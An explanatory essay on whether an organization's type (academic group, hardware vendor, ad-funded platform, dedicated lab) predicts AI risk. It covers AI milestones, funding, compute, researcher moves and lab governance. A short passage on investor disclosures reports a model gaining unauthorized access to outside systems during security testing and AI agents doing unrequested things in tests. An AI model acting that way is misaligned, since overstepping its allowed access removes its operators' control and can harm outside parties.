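# Organization type and AI risk: who produced the breakthroughs, who paid, and what that predicts

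## What does it mean for a type of organization to predict AI risk?

Universities did much of the early research in artificial intelligence (AI). Since then, chip and computer makers, internet companies funded by advertising, and companies founded to build advanced AI have all produced important systems. These organizations get their money from different people and answer to different people, which may affect how dangerous their work is. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected the ordinary for-profit form. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that they did so on the theory that a developer that aims only at profit will make unsafe choices when those are more profitable. Whether the theory holds depends partly on the empirical question of whether knowing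 an organization's type helps predict how risky its AI will be.

An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the output. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, which in practice means thousands of specialized chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes it a model with open weights. Outsiders can run and alter such a model on their own machines and train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall it. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from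 its models.

### Four types and thirteen developers

An academic group is a university or public research team that relies mainly on grants and salaries. A hardware vendor earns most of its money from chips or computers and also does AI research, as Nvidia does now. An ad-funded platform earns most of its revenue by advertising to the users of free services. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, are the large ones. A dedicated lab is one that was founded to build advanced AI. Companies that fit none of these descriptions are classified as "other".

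This scheme classifies academic groups, hardware vendors and ad-funded platforms by where their money comes from, but dedicated labs by their founding purpose, so one organization can fit two descriptions at once. Purpose is also harder to observe than money, because companies write their own mission statements. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares how companies define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and argues that the definitions help to legitimize the companies' own business models. For instance, OpenAI's definition is based on "economically valuable work" and Google's on cognitive tasks. What an organization did before it had anything to sell is better evidence of its purpose than its mission statement or its definition of AGI.

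If a lab has a corporate parent, meaning a company that owns it and can set its budget, leadership and release decisions, the lab counts as the same type of organization as its parent. Under this rule, thirteen current developers fall into the following types.

| Developer | Main revenue | Owner | Main paying customers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and model access | Investors, including Microsoft; a nonprofit foundation appoints the board | Businesses | Dedicated lab |
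| Anthropic | Access to Claude models | Public shareholders; founders and a trust hold control | Businesses | Dedicated lab |
| Mistral | Model access and licenses | Private investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | Businesses and governments, mostly European | Dedicated lab |
| Moonshot | Subscriptions and model access | Private investors, including Alibaba | Consumers and software developers | Dedicated lab |
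| Z.ai | Model access and custom installations | Public shareholders in Hong Kong | Businesses and public bodies, mostly Chinese | Dedicated lab |
| DeepSeek | Model access; a hedge fund paid for the early work | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and associates | Software developers | Dedicated lab (hard case) |
| Google DeepMind | Advertising, through Alphabet | Alphabet | Advertisers and cloud customers | Ad-funded platform (hard case) |
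| Meta | Advertising | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Advertisers | Ad-funded platform |
| Nvidia | Data-center chips | Public shareholders | Cloud companies and AI developers | Hardware vendor |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Public shareholders | Businesses | Other |
| Alibaba | Online commerce and cloud computing | Public shareholders | Merchants, shoppers and businesses | Other (hard case) |
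| IBM | Software and consulting | Public shareholders | Large businesses and governments | Other (hard case) |
| xAI | Satellite internet and rocket launches, through SpaceX | SpaceX | Households, businesses and governments | Other since 2026; dedicated lab before |

No academic group is on the list, since none now trains general-purpose models on the scale of these companies.

The classification of Google DeepMind matters most. Its founders set it up to build advanced AI, which would make it a dedicated lab, but it has belonged to Google since 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $63.35 billion from search and related services, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). YouTube's advertising added $11.2 billion, as Cobb reported in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).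 Advertising therefore supplied at least 58% of revenue, so Alphabet counts as an ad-funded platform, and DeepMind is classified with it. That label may not last, because cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.71 billion, rising from about 15% of Alphabet's revenue to 24%. At such rates, advertising would fall below half within about two years.

Alibaba earns its money from online shopping and cloud computing. Much of the shopping revenue comes from merchants paying for prominence on its sites, which is a form of advertising, but "other" fits better because users come to buy things and the company also sells them goods directly. An organization's type can also change over time. IBM was a hardware vendor when its chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and it now earns its money mainly from software and consulting. DeepSeek counts as a dedicated lab by purpose, though profits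 from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded, paid for its early models. With that backing, DeepSeek has had less need to please customers than the other labs in the table, so predictions based on what customers reward should work badly for it.

### Where risk concentrates

Harm to users is injury to people who rely on an AI system, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to hurt others, from fraud and propaganda to weapons of mass destruction. Loss of control means an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. Concentration of power means whoever controls the most capable systems gains power over markets, governments or citizens, and nobody else can check that power.

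Companies have begun to describe small instances of these risks to their investors. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Anthropic also disclosed that its model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet told regulators its AI agents had sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked for. A breach of a usage policy may not hurt anyone, and an agent that oversteps in a test is still far from one that nobody can stop.

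The claim that AI risks "concentrate" in certain organizations is ambiguous. It may mean that these organizations build the most dangerous capability, that their safeguards are weak, or that the harm falls on their users and neighbors. Suppose that a dedicated lab trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software and publishes the weights. A small hosting firm offers a copy without the safeguards, and a gang rents it to shut down a hospital in another country. The lab built the capability, the hosting firm had the weakest safeguards, and the harm fell on patients with no connection to either. An organization's type could predict who builds such a model without helping to predict which hospital is attacked.

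The evidence also differs, since tests of models bear on capability, audits and published policies on safeguards, and records of incidents on harm. Harm can be hard to attribute to one organization. By Nolan's account, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a harm that involves Claude may reach its victim through another company's service. For the gravest risks, the location of harm no longer distinguishes organizations. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as one giant negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, because a catastrophic system would threaten everybody, whoever had built it. They argue that caution at one lab therefore does little good if its competitors rush ahead.

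### Three routes from type to risk

If an organization's type affects AI risk, it must do so through some mechanism. The most familiar candidate is revenue, or what the organization's income rewards it for doing. In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users, and that they should plan around six months rather than two years. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Brockman's reason was that a company with public shareholders faces more scrutiny of its business figures. This focus could raise risk because work that will prevent an accident in two years earns nothing in six months, so someone has to defend it as an exception. But this is an inference about incentives. Brockman also promised to keep some long-term bets,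 and a memo about revenue does not show that safety work has shrunk.

Control here means the power to overrule a safety decision. Anthropic had to describe its arrangements in detail before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, which raised $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock. An investor who wanted a model released early therefore could not force the release just by voting, and the directors elected by the trust could hold the model back. However,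 the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Votes are also only part of control. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that put Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage, and Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers. A partner that brings in so many sales has ways to influence the company even without a vote. A board may also hold a power that it cannot use in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within about a week.

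Finally, resources limit what an organization can build. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that the company has contracted to buy $924.4 billion worth of chips, servers, electricity and other things, including video rights. No university could sign such contracts, so the largest models will not first show a dangerous ability at a university. But money also pays for testing, security and safety research, so a rich organization might well have more dangerous capabilities than others and also stronger safeguards.

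The routes also affect one another, because the resources that a lab needs for the frontier can increase the pressure to earn revenue and test the people who control the lab. Alphabet's commitments equal a little under two years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 25 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. That ratio overstates the strain, because Anthropic's revenue had grown more than thirteenfold in a year. Still, a dedicated lab with commitments that large needs its sales to keep growing, whatever its founders wanted, whereas a platform can pay for much of its AI from its existing business.

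### Prediction, cause and a small sample

Type can be a useful predictor even if none of these routes is real. Write T for an organization's type, R for high risk in one of the senses above, and C for the capability of its models. Type predicts risk if P(R | T), the probability of high risk given the type, differs between types. It predicts something that capability does not if P(R | T, C) still differs between types when the models are equally capable. The same comparison applies to the other rival explanations: how many people a model reaches, how the developer releases it, the country, and the individual leaders. The stronger claim that type causes risk means that changing an organization's type would change the risk, which statisticians write as a difference in P(R | do(T)).

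A regulator can use prediction alone to choose which companies to inspect first, but needs evidence that a legal form itself reduces risk to justify rewarding it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss lighter regulation and preference in government contracts for AI companies with better governance. They concede that these rewards make sense only if the structure itself discourages bad risks, and they wrote in 2024 that this was still unsettled.

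People choose their organizations, which makes it hard to show that an organization's type causes its conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted unusual structures because their founders already worried about safety, so careful conduct afterwards might come from that worry rather than the structure. Staff choose too. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that many employees joined for its safety mission and might leave if they felt the company had abandoned it. We can't tell from one company's record whether those employees would have behaved just as carefully in a different kind of company, or would have found that nobody there listened.

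The small number of organizations also limits what a ranking can show. The table holds six dedicated labs, two ad-funded platforms and one hardware vendor. Suppose someone ranks the labs and platforms on safety practice and both platforms come last. If type made no difference, this would still happen one time in 28, because there are 28 equally likely ways to pick two places out of eight. That just passes the usual scientific threshold of one in 20. If one lab ranked between the two platforms, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would rise to one in 14. If Google DeepMind counted as a dedicated lab, as its origins would allow, Meta would be the only platform against seven labs, and even a last-place finish would have a one in eight chance of happening at random. If Nvidia, the only hardware vendor, came last of all thirteen, the chance would be one in 13.

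Other differences between the companies make it even harder to tell whether organization type predicts risk. Even if capability, reach, release method, country and leadership each had only two categories, there would be 32 possible combinations and only thirteen companies. Some of these traits also overlap. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are half of the dedicated labs, and all three are Chinese and publish weights, so comparing labs with platforms partly means comparing countries and release methods. The thirteen companies also aren't independent of one another. For example, Amazon and Google sell Claude.

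The companies also change over time. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that hoped to fund itself through donations. By November 2026 it got most of its revenue from business customers, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), and had also started selling advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, which may have inflated the figure. That is about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue of about $50 billion a year, far too little to make it an ad-funded platform. Because the company's funding has changed, a finding about OpenAI needs a date, and the right label for any company is the one that fit when it made the decision in question.

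Such changes also help somewhat, because they allow a comparison of the same company before and after, with many of the same people and much of the same technology. Other industries offer larger samples. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, nonprofit foundations own ordinary businesses, which is the closest parallel to the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic tried. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find these businesses perform about as well financially as comparable for-profit companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on whether they do less harm to society, but it is also favorable. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to companies that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for compute.

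## Which kinds of organization produced the major AI milestones?

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Universities developed the basic methods over several decades, when neural networks had little commercial value. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the Perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights, in 1958, but nobody had a good way to train networks with more layers. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s, and cognitive scientists in San Diego revived them in the 1980s with backpropagation. This algorithm compares a network's output with the correct answer, then adjusts the weights layer by layer, from last to first.

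Since 2012, companies have produced most of the milestones. In the table below, each organization has the type that fit it at the time.

| Date | Milestone | Organization | Type | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems | Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND | Academic group, with a nonprofit institute | US Air Force, through RAND |
| 1958 | Perceptron | Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | Academic group | US Office of Naval Research |
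| 1966 | ELIZA, an early chatbot | MIT | Academic group | ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency |
| 1986 | Backpropagation for multilayer networks | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon | Academic group | US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation |
| 1989 | Neural network that read handwritten zip codes | AT&T Bell Labs | Other | Telephone revenue |
| 1997 | Deep Blue's chess win over Garry Kasparov | IBM | Hardware vendor | Computer sales |
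| 1997 | LSTM, a network for text and other sequences | Technical University of Munich and the Swiss institute IDSIA | Academic group | German public research grants |
| 2009 | ImageNet, a huge set of labeled photographs | Princeton and Stanford | Academic group | University funds and research grants |
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | Academic group | University pay and Canadian research funding |
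| 2015 | ResNet, a very deep image-recognition network | Microsoft | Other | Software sales |
| 2016 | AlphaGo's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol | Google DeepMind | Ad-funded platform | Mostly advertising |
| 2017 | Transformer | Google | Ad-funded platform | Mostly advertising |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Dedicated lab | Investors, chiefly Microsoft |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Google DeepMind | Ad-funded platform | Mostly advertising |
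| 2021 | Latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion | LMU Munich and Heidelberg, with the startup Runway | Academic group | German public research grants |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Dedicated lab | Investors, chiefly Microsoft |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with open weights | DeepSeek | Dedicated lab | Hedge fund profits |
| October 2026 | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI | Dedicated lab | Investors and customers |
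| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | Dedicated lab | Investors and customers |
| December 2026 | Proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Google DeepMind | Ad-funded platform | Mostly advertising |

The US military supported the first four entries with money that didn't depend on selling a product. Academic groups produced seven of the nine milestones before 2013 but only one of the eleven since. Dedicated labs produced five of those eleven, and ad-funded platforms produced four. Another historian would choose different entries, perhaps more from robotics or speech recognition, so the exact numbers mean little, but the shift away from academic groups after 2012 would probably appear in any reasonable list.

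The three results from 2026 are proofs of conjectures that academics had posed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture. That conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). At Google DeepMind, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory (Radar Digital, 2026). Two dedicated labs and an ad-funded platform produced similar results within two months. Their funding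 differs, but all three have very capable models and a great deal of compute, which is a more likely explanation of the results than organization type.

### AlexNet: university work on gaming chips

AlexNet is a neural network that recognizes what is in a photograph. Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had come to Toronto in 1987 as a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*, and had since worked mostly on methods that few other researchers took seriously.

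The team needed far more labeled pictures than it could collect itself. Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford, had begun ImageNet in 2006, aiming to cover every noun in English. Her group gathered pictures from the internet and paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest on the data, but by Hsu's account the best systems barely improved in the first two years.

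Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep getting better with more data, and persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written software to train image networks on graphics chips using Nvidia's CUDA system. Their network, AlexNet, had five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to detect features such as edges and textures anywhere in it, and three further layers that combined the results. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million pictures with two Nvidia gaming cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. One training run took five to six days, and the cards' memory limited the size of the network. In the 2012 contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Almost all leading computer vision papers soon used neural networks, which had rarely appeared in them before.

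AlexNet was academic work, but it relied on graphics cards that a hardware vendor had designed for video games and on photographs that the public had put online. In 2011 a Swiss academic group had already won four image-recognition contests with DanNet, a similar network that also ran on graphics cards but used smaller sets of pictures. Without AlexNet, another university team might well have had the same success within a year or two.

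Companies bid for the result almost immediately. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million, according to Technology Times's introduction to an extract from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Hinton instead founded a company with the two students and held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a young startup. Google won with $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025). Google's research director, Peter Norvig, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* that Google could also offer Hinton the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". The purchase included the AlexNet code. Hsu asked in 2020 to publish the code at the Computer History Museum, and the negotiations with Google took five years.

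### The Transformer: from Google to OpenAI

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Eight researchers working at Google published it in 2017 as a way to translate text. Earlier language systems mostly used LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. LSTMs are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before, and they tend to lose details from early in a long text.

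A Transformer relates all the words to one another directly, through a calculation called attention. For each word i, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then gives every word j a weight

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words m that the model may look at. The new representation of word i is the weighted average Σ_j w_ij v_j. In "the dog chased its tail", the model can learn to give "dog" a high weight when it processes "its". A chip can compute these weights for all the words at the same time, so the design suits graphics chips well. Attention itself came from academic research: Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to an older kind of translation network in 2014. Google's researchers found that they could drop the rest of the older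 network.

A well-funded university group, not just a large company, could have run the experiments in the Transformer paper. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all of them together took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, on one machine with eight Nvidia chips.

OpenAI scaled up the Transformer. Its GPT models are Transformers that learn to predict the next word of a text. GPT-1 had 0.12 billion parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, an increase of more than a thousandfold in two years. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. OpenAI then trained its models to follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) estimate that GPT-4, released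 in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, some 500,000 times Barnett's figure for the original Transformer experiments. They add that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in 2019, helped it scale so fast.

Google had the means to do the same. Its AI labs had led the growth in training compute for much of the 2010s, and Cottier and colleagues credit a 2018 Google paper, rather than OpenAI, with the Transformer variant that the GPT models use. Google had also built its own chatbots, but released one widely only after ChatGPT. OpenAI, a dedicated lab, therefore got more out of the idea than Google, the ad-funded platform that had it first.

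The difference in organization type and the people involved are both possible explanations. OpenAI had no existing business to protect and had committed itself to building general AI. It also had Sutskever, who had bet on scale with AlexNet, gone to Google with Hinton, and then left to co-found OpenAI, where he was chief scientist during the GPT years.

### Counting models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers many more cases. It uses a database from the research group Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Epoch AI assigned to a sector, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and two from other organizations.

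Industry is not one type of organization, however. The totals for single organizations help to divide it up:

| Organization | Type | Notable models, 2014–25 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | Ad-funded platform | 191 | 12 |
| Meta | Ad-funded platform | 86 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Dedicated lab | 59 | 19 |
| Microsoft | Other | 42 | 1 or none |
| Nvidia | Hardware vendor | 29 | 2 |
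| Stanford University | Academic group | 26 | 1 or none |
| Tsinghua University | Academic group | 26 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Other | 25 | 11 |
| Anthropic | Dedicated lab | 13 | 7 |

Over the whole period, Google and Meta produced 277 notable models, nearly four times as many as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic produced 26, while Google and Meta produced 15. Four smaller dedicated labs, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, added another 15 that year. The frontier seems to have moved twice, first from universities to the ad-funded platforms and then, at least partly, to the dedicated labs.

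These figures depend on how Epoch AI selects models. It chooses the entries by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. One criterion for inclusion is advancing the state of the art, which favors rich organizations because it usually takes a lot of compute. A company that releases a new version every few months can get several entries for largely the same work. And since the database lists only models, it omits backpropagation and ImageNet, two of the main academic contributions to the field.

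According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if industry and academia each account for at least 30% of its authors. *Attention Is All You Need*, the Transformer paper, has eight authors, one of whom gave the University of Toronto as his affiliation. That is 12.5%, so the Transformer counts as purely an industry model. A university with a small share of a model's authors can still get credit in the tallies for single organizations, which is probably why Tsinghua has four models for 2025 while academia as a whole has one.

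An affiliation also records where people worked when they published, which may not be where they learned their methods or had the idea. AlexNet counts as academic, but it would have counted as Google's if its three creators had published it a year later. Databases can also use affiliations from the wrong date. The one Cottier and colleagues used credited AlexNet to OpenAI because Sutskever worked there when a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, and they had to remove the entry by hand.

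Academia publishes far more AI papers than industry, even though industry produces most notable models. By Stanford HAI's count, academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while its share of notable models kept rising. One likely reason is that companies now publish less about their best work. The 2024 list may also change as recent papers gather more citations.

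Academia has published more papers than industry even on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own uses. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* counts 4,851 such papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industry institutions.

The averages per institution are close, at 7.9 and 8.7 papers. Google and Microsoft are the two largest single contributors in this 2025 count.

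### Who came up with the ideas?

A model combines many ideas, often from other organizations, so the maker of a notable model may have invented little of it. To find out where the ideas came from, Cottier and colleagues took innovations from a survey of large language models, found the earliest paper to introduce each one, and checked which of the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted it by June 2023. Google, not counting DeepMind, originated 14 of the innovations, which the ten models adopted 55 times in total. OpenAI originated five, with 19 adoptions, and Meta three, with 13.

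Google's lead comes mostly from other developers using its inventions. Only one of the ten models was Google's, so other developers made at least 41 of the 55 adoptions. The order of OpenAI and Meta is less certain, because Meta would overtake OpenAI if one disputed innovation, the use of prompts to teach a model a task, were excluded. The authors urge particular caution with these results because the choice of innovations and models was somewhat arbitrary.

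Their figures don't measure how much universities contributed, because they exclude innovations with only academic authors, such as Adam, a widely used method for adjusting weights during training. Barnett's catalog, which does include academic work, lists 36 innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and labels 29 of them as industry and seven as academic. Developers tend to cite their own colleagues, which inflates industry's share. DeepSeek, for example, had developed five of the 17 innovations in its own model. Two of the five innovations that both models used were academic: a way of splitting text into pieces, from Edinburgh, and an improved version of Adam, from Freiburg. This is a very small sample, but it suggests that universities account for a larger share of the ideas that spread widely.

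*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sectors on a much larger scale, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. It sorted the papers by whether their authors worked in academia, industry or both. Among papers from 2015, those by industry teams were 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be among the most-cited 10%. The paper also examined 173 well-known models and found that in 2022 industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art models and academic teams produced two.

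Academic teams wrote more novel papers than industry teams, according to Liang and colleagues, who measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of sources in a paper's references were. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for field, team size, seniority and year. Mixed teams wrote the most cited papers, largely because those teams were bigger, but their work was less novel than that of purely academic teams.

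A paper can combine references in an unusual way without containing an important idea. One of the highly novel papers that Liang and colleagues describe applied a known statistical method to chest X-rays, while their example of a highly cited paper is Adam. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, tested the finding with a different measure. They collected 17,783 papers on language processing and 25,305 US patents, identified the methods, tools, datasets and metrics mentioned in each, and calculated how far apart in meaning these were. Academia again scored higher, especially in patents. This makes the result less likely to be an accident of citation habits, though both studies still measure novelty as the combination of distant things. Neither study separates ad-funded platforms from dedicated labs, so they only support a difference between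 universities and companies.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Counting innovations treats them all as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much compute each one saves. If an old training method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches it with C / f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If f is always 2, the new method halves the compute everyone needs, but if f grows with C, those using the most compute save the largest fraction of it.

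Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They attributed about a fifth of this gain to the Transformer, measured on a logarithmic scale because such gains multiply. To find the sources of the gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced individual components of a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made a difference of less than a factor of two, and all of them together accounted for less than a factor of ten.

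They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. By extending the trend to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times more efficient.

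A second gain that depended on scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. OpenAI researchers proposed a rule in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain. Together the two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could account for, again on a logarithmic scale. Both came from Alphabet companies, which strengthens the case that an ad-funded platform originated the most valuable ideas of that period.

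The estimate rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the slope of the trend would change the factor of 352 considerably. The experiments did not test better training data, and the analysis stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. The reconstructed total is also only 3,360, a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate.

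If the pattern holds, an organization with little compute is at a disadvantage even in research that needs little compute. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations in his catalog would have been possible with no more than eight modern chips, so many academic groups have enough compute to invent such things. But an idea whose value grows with scale may show little benefit in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, and a university that could test such a method only on small models would have good reason to drop it.

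## What changed when the frontier moved from universities to companies?

Companies took the lead in AI as skilled people, data and compute became more important. They gathered data in the ordinary course of business, because searches, messages and purchases leave records. Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed measured the shift in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Eastwood reports in *Study* that they found about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier, and that industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to AI research, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

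### Pay and job moves

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic publications to US Census records of jobs and pay to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, including those who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. At the 99th percentile, annual pay in 2015 dollars rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. The industry figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so the real gap is probably wider.

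Over the 2010s and into the 2020s, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Among those under 40, moves to large firms at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the Transformer, which suited companies that already had plenty of data and chips. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the increase may only reflect Google's move into the older group. "Industry" in this study also means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, and the categories do not separate ad-funded platforms from dedicated labs.

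The study also compared academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had changed universities and obtaining about six times as many patents, though from a low base. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which makes it more likely that the new employer caused the change. Still, some people who were ready to stop publishing may have chosen a company for that reason.

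Publishing helps companies find researchers they want to hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less. The study estimates that this reduces public research by about 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

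### What academic groups could no longer do

Academic groups lost much of their ability to build frontier models and to reproduce or inspect other people's. The decline in building is the easiest to measure. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) looked at the top quarter of 650 models, ranked by how much compute they used for their time. Academic labs made around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

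More money would solve only part of this problem. Training on thousands of chips takes engineers who can split a model across machines and repair failures during a run, whereas a PhD project usually belongs to one person or a small team. Many academics may not have wanted to compete either, since a slightly better score on a familiar task matters more to a company than to a scientist looking for something new. The hardware gap was smaller in everyday research. In 2021, industry teams at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams, but only around 30% of them had better equipment than the best academic groups.

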